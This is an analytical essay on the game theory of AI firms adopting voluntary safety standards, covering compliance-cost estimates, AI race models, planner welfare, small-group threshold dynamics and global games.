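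So diversity helps an industry at 5% adoption and harms one at 90%. Adoption of 40% is much better than 5% if each adopter makes its own product safer, but it may be only slightly better if the standard exists to prevent a disaster that any one developer could cause.

### When firms form two clusters

Every distribution so far has had at most one peak, but an industry of large incumbents and small entrants might have two. In an appendix, Gordon and colleagues show that each peak can produce its own wedge on the map, and that adoption has three stable levels where the wedges overlap.

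A horizontal line across the rescaled distribution at height σ/K shows how many peaks matter. A peak below the line has no effect, and neighbouring peaks count as one if the dip between them stays above it. Stronger peer influence lowers the line, which can first make a second peak matter and later make the two count as one.

Their simplest case has only two values of willingness to pay, each held by half the population. In the running example, this could mean that large firms value the standard at $150,000 more than the average and small firms at $150,000 less. The firms' gains from adopting would then be:

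| Share adopting | Gain to a large firm | Gain to a small firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | -$170,000 | -$470,000 |
| Half (the large firms) | $130,000 | -$170,000 |
| All | $430,000 | $130,000 |

All three rows are stable equilibria. Once adoption passes 28%, all the large firms adopt, but adoption then stops rising because the small firms won't adopt until it reaches 78%. Each small firm would gain $130,000 if they all adopted. Letting firms within each cluster differ by a standard deviation of $50,000 barely changes the three levels.

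This example has three stable levels, although its overall spread is smaller than in the original example, which had two. The average and the spread alone therefore don't reveal the middle level, where adoption stops. An observer could mistake adoption by half the industry for steady progress or for proof that small firms don't want the standard. If peer influence were above $940,000, adoption would spread to the small firms without outside help.

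Assuming equal clusters is optimistic for AI. If only five firms in a hundred are large, adoption by all five adds only $30,000 to any firm's gain. Each large firm would still lose $140,000, so the five could not sustain the standard on their own. This calculation weights every firm equally. A few large developers could form a stable first cluster if customers pay attention to market share rather than the number of adopters, or if large developers compare themselves only with each other.

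### What is known about AI firms' costs

Nobody appears to have published the distribution of compliance costs across AI firms, or of what those firms would pay to follow a standard. The available estimates are for typical firms, and nearly all of them cover the costs of legal duties.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models, based on a strict draft of the European Union's AI Act. It puts the cost at about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with a hundred times more. The investment needed to build the model rises from €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance falls from 1.34% of investment to 0.07%. Developers therefore face similar costs in euros, which would make adoption more likely to get stuck at the low level. But if the gains from a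 good reputation grow with a company's sales, the cost may be trivial for the largest developers and decisive for smaller ones, so their willingness to adopt would differ more.

The bunching is also largely an assumption. The Future Society started with five extra staff working for three months, lengthened their work by a third for each tenfold increase in computing, and added a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. It did not observe what any developer spent.

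For the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the figures vary more:

- The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports €301,200 in one of several scenarios for a small provider.
- *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites costs of up to €400,000 for some systems.
- Germany's statistical office, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, estimated about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that.

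These differences are between estimators, not between firms, so they can't be used to estimate σ. Neither can the often-repeated figure of 17%, which *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives as an upper estimate of the Act's share of an AI system's total expense. The figures of 17% for one kind of system and 0.07% for the largest models are weak evidence of two clusters, because they refer to different duties as well as different products.

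American estimates have a similar gap. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a proposed federal reporting rule for developers of advanced models. The government expected the rule to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, which gives an average of 333 hours but not the range. For California's privacy risk assessments, officials assumed that every business would spend 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Rinehart objects that many small businesses would have to hire consultants at $148 an hour, which raises the cost of the same work to $17,760. If he is right, the costs of firms with and without compliance staff could form two clusters even when the firms have identical duties.

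Researchers have measured compliance costs better outside AI. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) uses data on occupations to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. This share varies widely within industries as well as between them. It is highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, 18% higher than at large ones. Fixed costs help explain why the share falls above that size, and lighter rules and weaker enforcement may explain why it is lower at the smallest firms. A voluntary standard with the same requirements for every firm would still impose fixed costs, without lighter rules for small firms, so it would probably burden the smallest firms most.

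*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the cost of the EU's privacy law fell mainly on small firms, although production costs overall rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also warns that small developers may lack the staff to comply.

Given this evidence, a lopsided distribution, perhaps with two peaks, seems more likely than a symmetric bell curve. But we can't estimate f from it, and the thresholds in the table above range from 1.41 to 3.46, so we can't tell whether AI firms are bunched enough for a trap.

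Some laws divide firms into two groups. California's frontier AI law places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework for managing their models' risks. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* counts about five to eight such companies. The law makes the practice compulsory for the largest developers and leaves it voluntary for the rest, though the threshold is not evidence that the two groups face different costs. In the two-cluster example, a rule like this would make all the large firms adopt the practice, but each small firm would still lose $170,000 if it adopted too.

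## Is adopting a safety standard a coordination problem or a race?

An industry can have two stable levels of adoption only if firms' decisions are complements, meaning that a firm gains more from adopting when its rivals adopt too. If decisions are substitutes, a firm gains less from adopting when its rivals do, so the curve of resulting adoption against expected adoption slopes downwards. It then crosses the diagonal, where the two are equal, only once, and a temporary push can't move the industry to a second stable level. For AI firms, adoption by rivals strengthens some reasons to adopt and weakens others.

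### Why a rival's safety can help or hurt

A firm that adopts a safety standard loses no ground if its rivals bear the same cost, but it gives up the customers it could have taken from them by staying out. Equal burdens therefore make adoption decisions complements only if a firm loses more by being the only slow one than it gains by being the only fast one. Suppose two firms share a market worth 4 per round, safety costs 1, and a firm that skips it works 1.5 times as fast and wins customers in proportion. Before paying for safety, two equally fast firms get 2 each. If only one is safe, it gets 1.6 and its rival gets 2.4, so the slow firm loses 0.4 and the fast firm gains 0.4. Adopting then costs a firm 1.4 whatever its rival does, so there is no peer influence and neither firm adopts. The loss could be larger than the gain for a developer that would lose its investors if it fell behind.

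The shared costs and customer expectations described earlier more directly give each firm a stronger reason to adopt the standard when others do. Regulators can also come to expect a practice that most firms follow, and a firm that doesn't follow it then has to explain why.

But a firm can also benefit from its industry's reputation without contributing to it. If customers cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones, they judge all of them together. Adoption decisions are then substitutes, meaning that one firm's adoption weakens another's incentive to adopt, if the first few adopters do most to improve the shared reputation and later ones add little. If every adopter adds the same amount, firms still have an incentive to free-ride, but a rival's adoption doesn't change it.

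Peer influence is the sum of all these effects, but published models of AI competition cover only some of them. The models below focus on speed, risk and the temptation to free-ride on others' caution, and leave out shared auditors and the industry's reputation.

### Races that can end in disaster

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the market in the example above, and adds a prize and a possible disaster. In its main example, a safe firm takes 100 rounds to finish the race, and the winner gets 10,000, or half of that in a tie. Two safe firms average 51 each per round. An unsafe firm may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. If there is no disaster, two unsafe firms finish sooner and average 77 each per round, while an unsafe firm racing a safe one averages 152.4 and the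 safe firm averages 0.6.

The number of equilibria follows from these payoffs and the probability of disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Gain from being safe if the rival is unsafe | Gain from being safe if the rival is safe | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | -68.7 | -86.2 | Both unsafe |
| 50% | -37.9 | -25.2 | Both unsafe |
| 70% | -22.5 | 5.3 | Both safe or both unsafe |
| 85% | -11.0 | 28.1 | Both safe or both unsafe |

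At a 10% chance of disaster, the firms' decisions are substitutes: a firm has less reason to be safe when its rival is safe, because a safe rival is easy to beat. At 50% the decisions are complements, so a safe rival makes safety more attractive, but not enough to stop the firm from cutting corners. A second equilibrium, in which both firms are safe, appears when the chance of disaster reaches about two thirds. In a large population where firms meet rivals at random, the share of firms that must already be safe before others do better by joining them is 81% at a 70% chance of disaster and 28% at an 85% chance. When the chance of disaster is above 99%, safety is the only equilibrium.

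These results depend heavily on the assumption that an unsafe firm loses everything in a disaster. If it lost only half of its earnings, safety would not be an equilibrium even if disaster were guaranteed, because half of 152.4 is 76.2, which is still more than 51.

Han and colleagues then let firms make a conditional promise before the race. A firm that promises acts safely if its rival has also promised, and otherwise cuts corners. A firm that refuses can no longer race against a safe rival, so the most it can earn falls from 152.4 to 77. Ignoring the small cost of making an agreement, mutual safety now pays more than refusing once the chance of disaster exceeds 34%. Being the first to offer also carries almost no risk.

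The promise works only if firms can punish those who break it. In the model, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If it also slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher still wins. If it slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops, and some cheats survive in the simulations.

Han and colleagues' case against punishing all unsafe work is weaker. They count unsafe development as collectively better when the chance of disaster is below about a third, because two unsafe firms then earn more on average than two safe ones. At 30%, for example, the unsafe firms earn an average of 53.9 each, while the safe firms earn 51. This comparison counts only the racing firms, and few people outside the race would accept a 30% chance of disaster so that those firms could earn more.

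Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks, where each firm competes with its neighbours and tends to copy the more successful of them. On a grid, where every firm has the same number of neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks with a few highly connected firms, unsafe development became much less common when the prize was close, even at risks where two firms calculating their best replies would both cut corners. The network changes what firms copy, because a highly connected firm adds up its earnings from many races and so looks successful to its neighbours. It does not change the payoffs of each pairwise race, so it does not create a second equilibrium between two calculating firms. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of links, the reduction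 in unsafe development nearly disappeared. The result applies only to an industry where firms imitate whoever earns most in total.

In a race model where customers abandon an unsafe firm that is found out, a firm gains less from being safe if its rival is also safe. The decisions are substitutes because a safe firm picks up the customers of an exposed rival, and a safe rival is never exposed. For example, in a long race, where the final prize hardly matters, and leaving disasters aside, a 60% chance of being found out means that being safe gains a firm 0.76 per round against an unsafe rival but only 0.04 against a safe one. In general, a rival's safety lowers the gain by q²b/2, where q is the chance of being found out and b is the value of the market per round. Customers who punish carelessness therefore give each firm a reason to be safe, but not necessarily a reason to follow others. For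 that, customers' expectations must rise as more firms adopt.

### Leaving caution to others

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models ethics guidelines as a group project that succeeds if the number of members following them reaches a threshold. If too few do, every member, including those that followed the guidelines, risks losing part of what it has. A member that follows them gives up the same amount whether or not the group succeeds, so it gains only if its own choice brings the group to the threshold. Members' decisions are complements while the group is short of the threshold and substitutes once others have reached it.

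Suppose that groups have ten members, five of whom must follow the standard for the group to succeed. Failure costs each member half its wealth on average, and following the standard costs a tenth. A member then follows if it has at least a one-in-five chance of being decisive. If groups are drawn at random, this happens when between 33% and 56% of the population follows. Below 33%, following dies out. Above 33%, the population settles at 56%, and the rest free ride. If groups have twenty members and need ten followers, the chance of being decisive never exceeds 18%, so the only equilibrium is that nobody follows.

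The number of equilibria depends on the cost, the perceived loss, the threshold and the size of the group. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend separate, low-cost proposals aimed at small groups. This is consistent with Schelling's warning that shrinking a group can destroy its better equilibrium, because the benefit in his case depended on the number of adopters, while the threshold here is a fraction of the group.

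The model fits a safety standard best if firms mainly fear a shared disaster or a public backlash against all of them. It does not include customers who favour firms that follow the standard, and LaCroix and Mohseni assume that the harm to a firm's reputation from not following is smaller than the cost of following. If it were larger, protecting its reputation would be reason enough for a firm to follow.

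### Racing to release

In two models from 2026, safety is a matter of timing. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each decide whether to deploy a new system now or spend a period testing it first. A firm that deploys before its rival keeps more than half the market. An unsafe system causes an accident in its first period on the market, and its owner pays part of the damage.

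When tests are perfect, waiting is best for the two firms together if deploying an untested system loses money on average. What each firm does alone depends on the size of the first-mover gain:

- If the gain is larger than the expected loss from deploying early, both firms rush whatever the other does.
- If it is less than half the expected loss, both wait.
- In between, both may rush or both may wait, and both earn more by waiting.

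The factor of a half arises because two firms that deploy together split the market, and therefore the expected loss. A firm expects to lose less from deploying early if its rival does the same, so waiting is more attractive when the rival also waits. The decisions are therefore complements, and a race can also be a coordination problem. Choi and colleagues describe the middle case as driven by "fear of missing out".

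Less accurate tests can turn the same decisions into substitutes. Suppose any flaw is present in both firms' systems, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, and an accident costs a firm as much as a safe system earns it in a period. Both periods count equally. With perfect tests, there are two equilibria if the chance of a flaw is between 52% and 55%. If tests catch only three quarters of flaws and the chance of a flaw is between 55% and 58%, one firm deploys and the other waits to see what happens. The waiting firm then learns more from watching its rival's system in use than from testing its own. A standard for testing before release is therefore more likely to have two stable levels of adoption if the tests are accurate.

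Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, lets two firms choose any release date and finds a single equilibrium, in which both release too early. In the numerical example, the first to release gets 70% of the market. If both planned to release at time 2.40, the date a monopolist would choose, each would earn 0.36. A firm that released an instant earlier would earn 0.50, so no agreement to release late can last. Qi concludes that both release at time 0.38 and that promises to wait make no difference unless firms can observe and punish a breach.

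Firms do have an incentive to undercut each other, but Qi's equilibrium does not follow from these payoffs. If both firms release at 0.38, each earns 0.15, and either could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 while its rival goes first. Models of this type usually end with one early leader and one late follower, which makes the decisions look more like substitutes. Undercutting by an instant is also possible only if firms can choose any date. A firm either has a certificate or doesn't, so it cannot undercut a rival's certificate this way.

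Together, the models suggest that a standard is most likely to have two stable levels of adoption when the harm from an accident falls mainly on the firm that causes it, the first-mover advantage is moderate, and firms learn more from their own tests than from a rival's mistakes. Rules that make unsafe firms pay for accidents can therefore create a second stable level as well as make safety more attractive.

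### Do firms gain from high adoption?

Even if an industry has two stable levels of adoption, its firms may not prefer the high one. Brock and Durlauf rank the two levels in Proposition 5 by the sign of the private net benefit h. If h is negative, the average firm is better off at the low level. In Gordon and colleagues' model, however, no firm is worse off at the high level, whatever the sign of h, and every firm that adopts there gains.

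Both results apply to the running example, and firms make the same choices under both. The table shows the payoff from each choice for a firm with average circumstances, then the average payoff when every firm chooses what is best for itself.

| | 5% adopt | 90% adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **Brock and Durlauf** | | |
| Adopting | -$144,000 | $110,000 |
| Staying out | $144,000 | -$110,000 |
| Average after choosing | $149,500 | $120,600 |
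| **Gordon and colleagues** | | |
| Adopting | -$288,000 | $220,000 |
| Staying out | $0 | $0 |
| Average after choosing | $5,500 | $230,800 |

Under both sets of payoffs, when 5% of firms have adopted, adopting is worth $288,000 less than staying out, and when 90% have, it is worth $220,000 more. A firm's decision depends only on this difference. But when adoption moves from 5% to 90%, the average firm loses $28,900 in Brock and Durlauf's model and gains $225,300 in Gordon and colleagues' model.

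The average in the table is ln(2 cosh(β(h + Jm)))/β with Brock and Durlauf's payoffs and ln(1 + e^(2β(h + Jm)))/β with those of Gordon and colleagues. From the low-adoption equilibrium to the high-adoption one, the first average falls by 0.29/β and the second rises by 2.25/β.

The models differ in how they treat firms that don't adopt the standard. In Brock and Durlauf's model, a non-adopter gains when other firms also stay out and loses when they adopt. The same level of agreement is worth as much to firms that all stay out as to firms that all adopt, so the private term h determines which outcome is better for them. In the model of Gordon and colleagues, a non-adopter's payoff is zero whatever other firms do, just as a person without a telephone is unaffected by how many others have one.

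Real standards may lie anywhere between these cases, or outside them. Let θ be the fraction of peer influence that works by harming non-adopters, with the rest working by helping adopters. It is 0 for Gordon and colleagues and a half for Brock and Durlauf. In the running example, moving from low to high adoption changes the average firm's payoff by

$225,300 - $508,500 × θ.

The average firm gains from high adoption if θ is below 44%. The source of peer influence therefore affects welfare even when it doesn't affect the number of equilibria. Shared auditors help adopters without affecting other firms, so θ is near 0. If customers grow suspicious of the few suppliers without a certificate, the effect is mainly to harm non-adopters, so θ is near 1 and high adoption would cost the average firm $283,000. Every firm would be paying for a certificate mostly to avoid looking worse than the others.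 If rivals' adoption also benefits firms that stay out, for example because adopters become slower and lose customers to them, θ is negative and the average firm gains more than $225,300.

Firms can also disagree in ways that an average doesn't show. If differences between firms are permanent, about 42% would be better off at high adoption with Brock and Durlauf's payoffs, and 58% would be worse off. Most firms would therefore vote against the standard, although 90% would follow it once adoption was high. With the payoffs of Gordon and colleagues, 90% would gain and 10% would be indifferent.

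### What a planner would choose

In Propositions 8 to 11, Brock and Durlauf compare these equilibria with the choices of a planner who decides for every firm and wants the highest total payoff. When a firm adopts, it ignores the effect on other firms' payoffs, but the planner includes it. In the proportional form of the model, where the social part of the payoff is Jωm, this doubles peer influence. The planner's average choice solves

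m = tanh(βh + 2βJm),

and the planner picks the solution with the same sign as h. In the running example, that is adoption of 0.2%, so even the low equilibrium of 5% has too many adopters. Each of them slightly spoils the agreement among the rest.

In the conformity form, where firms lose by standing out from the average, the doubling disappears. A small rise in adoption helps existing adopters exactly as much as it harms the others, so a firm's choice has no net effect on everyone else. The planner then chooses one of the equilibria that firms could reach by themselves, again the one whose sign matches that of h. The planner can therefore improve on firms' own choices only by coordinating them on that equilibrium. With h at -0.1, the industry at 5% adoption is already there and needs no coordination.

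With the payoffs of Gordon and colleagues, the same reasoning leads to nearly universal adoption, at 99.98%. Adopters help other adopters and harm no one, so the planner would include even firms that refuse to adopt when 90% of their rivals have. These firms would lose by adopting and need compensation, but the average payoff would rise by a further $49,000. A government therefore could not tell from adoption data alone whether firms would be best off if almost every firm adopted or almost none did.

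### Harm to outsiders

All these comparisons count only the firms' own payoffs. If h is negative and much of peer influence works by harming non-adopters, the case for a push has to rest on harm to people outside the industry, which Brock and Durlauf's model leaves out. Otherwise, the firms' own gains may be enough to justify a push.

Raising adoption can be worthwhile even if the harm it prevents is not large. With Brock and Durlauf's payoffs, moving the example from 5% to 90% adoption is worthwhile if each additional adopter spares outsiders more than $34,000 of harm. The planner, who can choose any adoption share, would switch from almost no adoption to almost full adoption once that figure passed $20,000, the amount the average firm loses by adopting when half of its rivals have adopted.

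Both of the 2026 models include such harm. In Qi's model, the planner counts it but firms ignore it. Choi and colleagues calculate what part of it firms should pay. A single firm's incentives match society's if its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm from an accident and C is what consumers gain for every dollar of the firm's profit. If an accident does $10 million of harm and consumers gain $4 per dollar of profit, the firm should pay $2 million. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a fifth of the benefit. With two firms, the right liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other.

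Assuming a fixed amount of harm per firm does not work for a standard meant to prevent a catastrophe that any one firm could cause, because the benefit of high adoption then depends on how dangerous the remaining firms are. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, each non-adopter independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and adopters pose no risk. Raising adoption from 5 firms to 90 cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe from 62% to 10%. If each non-adopter's chance is instead 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is still 65% with 90 adopters, and most of the benefit would come from the last few firms, which are the hardest to persuade.

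## Does the result hold when there are only a handful of firms?

The model assumes a large population, which fits the many companies that might seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate better than the handful of frontier developers. A group of six firms can still have a low and a high equilibrium, but the outcome depends on which firms are in the group, what each privately believes, which rivals each watches, and luck.

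### One firm's threshold can decide the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person does. Suppose six firms have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for adopting a standard. The first adopts unprompted, which is enough for the second, then for the third, and so on until all six have adopted. If the second firm's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first firm still adopts, but no firm has a threshold of 1, so adoption stops there, even though the average threshold has risen only from 2.5 to 2.67.

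Granovetter's example was two crowds of 100 people, each on the verge of a riot, that differed only in one person's threshold for joining in. He imagined newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker break a window.

Full adoption remains an equilibrium in the altered industry, because each firm would see five others adopting and none needs more than five. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Granovetter, who asked where a group ends up if it starts from zero, with Schelling, who looked for every level that could sustain itself. In the altered industry, if any one additional firm adopted, all the rest would follow.

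The outcome therefore depends heavily on who happens to be in the group. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100 drawn from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. If a crowd had exactly one person at each threshold, everyone would riot, yet more than half of the random crowds end with one rioter or none. In random groups of six firms, with thresholds of 0 to 5 equally common, all six adopt 36% of the time and none adopts 33% of the time.

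The running example also gives mixed results if differences between firms are permanent and each firm responds to the share of the other five that adopt. A randomly chosen firm has a 3.9% chance of adopting alone and a 94.3% chance of adopting if all five rivals have. Zero adoption is then an equilibrium in 79% of six-firm groups (0.961⁶), and full adoption is one in 70% (0.943⁶). Both are equilibria in 54% of groups. In the rest, at least one firm adopts, or refuses to adopt, regardless of what the others do. Knowing the exact distribution of willingness to pay is therefore not enough to tell whether a particular group of six firms is in a trap.

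*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) tested whether a little randomness in each decision would smooth out these accidents. The simulated people occasionally joined too early or dropped out. Their thresholds averaged 25% of the group, with a spread at which Granovetter had found outcomes especially sensitive. In groups of 1,000, everybody joined within ten rounds. In groups of ten, outcomes still varied after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, not much below the 27 points without randomness. Small groups tend to have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer members who might bridge a gap by accident.

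### How often would chance move six firms?

Brock and Durlauf's firms draw new circumstances each round, so chance alone can carry a small industry across the tipping share. A rough estimate gives each of six firms the adoption probability of the large-population equilibrium. At the low equilibrium this is p = 0.053. Four firms must adopt together to exceed the tipping share of 60%, and the binomial formula gives

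P(4 or more adopt) = 15p⁴(1 - p)² + 6p⁵(1 - p) + p⁶ ≈ 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,000 a round. At the high equilibrium, each firm stays out with probability q = 0.0995, and three refusals bring adoption down to 50%:

P(3 or more refuse) = 20q³(1 - q)³ + 15q⁴(1 - q)² + 6q⁵(1 - q) + q⁶ ≈ 0.016,

or about 1 in 64.

These figures assume that firms draw their circumstances independently, choose at the same time and can freely reverse their decisions. They also assume that the switch happens in a single jump, which is badly wrong if firms respond to what their rivals actually did. Six firms can't be at exactly 5% adoption, so usually none has adopted and occasionally one has, which makes a second more likely. If k of the six adopted in the last round, and each firm counts itself in the share, each now adopts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(3.2 - k)).

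| Adopters last round | Chance that each firm adopts | Chance that four or more adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 3% |
| 3 | 45% | 26% |
| 4 | 69% | 73% |
| 5 | 86% | 96% |
| 6 | 94% | 99.7% |

Adoption can thus climb in steps, from none to one, then to two or three, and then past the tipping share. Starting from none, the six firms first reach four adopters after about 170 rounds on average, far sooner than the single-jump estimate implies. Starting from six, they first fall to three or fewer after about 23 rounds. (Some crossings are brief, since an industry with four adopters has a 27% chance of dropping back in the next round.)

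If firms reconsider once a year, high adoption would last a couple of decades and low adoption nearly two centuries. If they reconsider with every quarterly release, high adoption might last less than six years. Permanent differences between firms would make both levels last longer, because there would be fewer new draws to disrupt them.

Over a very long period, four or more of the six firms follow the standard in 12% of rounds. With twenty firms and the same payoffs, adoption is above the tipping share in only about 0.1% of rounds. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) proved a related result for people who repeatedly play a coordination game, know only part of what others did before and sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time.

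Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob found much the same in a separate model. In games with two equilibria, the one that takes more mistakes to upset prevails. In the six-firm example, it takes four mistaken adoptions to upset zero adoption but only three mistaken refusals to upset full adoption, so zero adoption prevails.

That count assumes mistakes are equally common at both levels. Lawrence Blume studied the logistic rule used here, under which costly mistakes are rarer. In the example this strengthens the result, because a firm loses more by deviating from the low equilibrium ($288,000) than from the high one ($220,000), and so deviates from the low one less often.

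These results are of little use for predicting the next ten years. The rarer mistakes are, the longer an industry stays at its current level of adoption, and a standard could become obsolete before chance moved the industry to the other level.

### Private doubts can leave only one equilibrium

In the two-firm assurance game, each firm knows exactly what adoption is worth to both of them. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, showed that a little uncertainty about these payoffs can eliminate one of the equilibria. In what they called a *global game*, each player gets a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs and has to guess the other player's estimate.

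In their example, adopting is worth θ to a firm if its rival also adopts and θ - 1 if the rival doesn't, while staying out is worth 0. If both firms know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, they may both adopt or both stay out. The running example fits this form if one unit of payoff is $600,000. An average firm gains $280,000 when every rival adopts, so θ is 0.467.

Now suppose each firm's estimate of θ has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

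1. A firm whose estimate is below 0 stays out, because it expects to lose even if its rival adopts.
2. A firm whose estimate is 0.1 sees a 24% chance that its rival's estimate is below 0 and that the rival therefore stays out. Its expected gain from adopting is at most 0.1 - 0.24, so it stays out too. The same goes for every estimate below 0.15.
3. Firms now know that no rival with an estimate below 0.15 will adopt, which makes staying out better for every estimate below 0.25. Repeating the step raises the limit to 0.31, then 0.36, and eventually 0.5.
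4. The same reasoning works downwards from firms whose estimate is above 1, which always adopt. It lowers the limit above which firms adopt from 1 to 0.5.

The only strategy left is to adopt if the estimate is above 0.5 and stay out if it is below. The cutoff is still 0.5 when the errors are much smaller, as long as they aren't zero. The outcome that survives is the *risk-dominant* one. For identical firms, this is the outcome each would choose if it thought its rival was equally likely to adopt or stay out.

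Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that the cutoff is the same for any number of firms when the gain from adopting rises in proportion to the share of others that adopt. A firm can find this cutoff by treating every adoption share from 0 to 100% as equally likely and doing what is best on average. In Brock and Durlauf's notation, the gain is 2h + 2Jm, and m averages zero under that belief, so the average gain is 2h. Identical firms therefore adopt if h is positive and stay out if it is negative, however strong peer influence is.

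In the running example, 2h is -$20,000, so no firm adopts when firms have slight private doubts, even though adopting would be worth $280,000 more than staying out if every firm adopted. If the standard returned a little over $20,000 more to each firm, they would all adopt.

### When two equilibria survive

Public information can bring the second equilibrium back. Suppose everyone shares a public estimate of θ with a standard error of τ, and each firm also has a private estimate with a standard error of σ. Morris and Shin find that there is only one equilibrium, whatever the public estimate is, if

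(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

In the running example, private estimates must be accurate to about $21,000 to guarantee a single equilibrium if the public estimate is accurate to $60,000, and to about $5,000 if the public estimate is accurate to $30,000. Two stable levels are therefore more plausible for a certificate with known prices and a public register than for a new kind of model testing whose value each developer has to guess.

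Even when there is only one equilibrium, public news can have a large effect. Suppose the standard error is $60,000 for the public estimate and $18,000 for each private one. If the public estimate of the gain at full adoption is $280,000, a firm adopts only if its own best estimate, based on both sources, is above about $402,000. If an announcement raises the public estimate to $320,000, that threshold falls to about $198,000. The $40,000 increase lowers the threshold by about $204,000 because every firm knows that its rivals have heard the news too.

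Past adoption is also public information. A firm that has seen nine in ten of its rivals keep a certificate for years has no reason to treat every adoption share as equally likely. But a history of high adoption isn't always enough to sustain it. Morris and Shin describe models in which the common payoff keeps changing in public view and players can revise their choices only occasionally. Under certain conditions, only the risk-dominant choice survives in these models too, because each player must allow for what others will do once the payoff has changed. High adoption is therefore more likely to last if the standard's value changes slowly compared with how often firms reconsider it. That may not be true of frontier AI, where a testing method can become outdated within a few model generations.

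Brock and Durlauf's model can have two stable equilibria even though firms have private information about themselves, because a firm learns nothing about its rivals from its own circumstances. In a global game, a firm with a low estimate suspects that its rivals have low estimates too. Independent differences between firms remove the second equilibrium only if they are large relative to peer influence.

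Carlsson and van Damme's result also covers two unequal firms. Each firm needs some level of confidence that the other will adopt, and both adopt if the two levels add up to less than 100%. Suppose one firm would lose $170,000 by adopting alone and the other $470,000, and a rival's adoption is worth $600,000 to each. The first needs to be 28% sure that its rival will adopt and the second 78%, which adds up to 107%, so neither adopts. Two firms that each faced the average of these losses would need to be 53% sure, which gives the same total, so the difference between the firms doesn't change the outcome here.

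Outcomes are harder to predict in larger groups of unequal firms. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin mention a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the others. The sign of h is therefore a reasonable guide to the outcome for a group of similar developers, but a poor one for an industry with a single dominant firm.

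### Whom each firm watches

So far every firm has responded to all of its rivals equally. Suppose instead that six identical average firms form a ring, and each responds only to its two neighbours. With the running example's payoffs, a firm gains by adopting only if both neighbours adopt. Suppose all six have adopted, and then two neighbouring firms drop the standard. Neither returns, because each now has a neighbour that has not adopted. The firms on either side of them drop out in the next round, and the last two drop out a round later.

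If every firm watched all the others, the same industry would recover. Each of the four remaining adopters would see three of its five rivals adopting, or 60%, which is more than the 53% it needs. The two that left would see four of five adopting and would adopt again.

On the ring, a firm with one neighbour that adopts and one that stays out will adopt if h is positive and stay out if h is negative. If 2h were $20,000 instead of -$20,000, two neighbouring adopters would be enough to lead every firm on the ring to adopt, even if there were a thousand. Morris and Shin point out that this spread follows the same logic as a global game. It can also make local conditions affect distant players. In one of their examples, players along a line watch those nearby, and investing is never worthwhile in one stretch of the line. If investing is not risk-dominant anywhere on the line, nobody invests,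 including distant players who could have kept investing among themselves.

Adoption can last in one cluster of firms without spreading to another when firms mostly watch others in their own cluster. Suppose the six firms are split evenly between two countries, and each watches its two compatriots and one foreign firm. If all three firms in one country adopt, each sees two of its three rivals (67%) adopting and keeps the standard. Each firm in the other country sees only one of three adopting and stays out. Adoption stays at half whether 2h is -$20,000 or $20,000, because in either case a firm joins only if at least 47% of its rivals have adopted.

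A firm may also give some rivals more weight than others. In Granovetter's example, a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined a riot. He has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Granovetter also simulated the effect of such friendships on his two crowds. The crowd that had stopped at one rioter rarely got beyond five or ten. In the crowd where everybody had rioted, the most common outcome was now a single rioter, because friendships upset the exact order in which people had to join.

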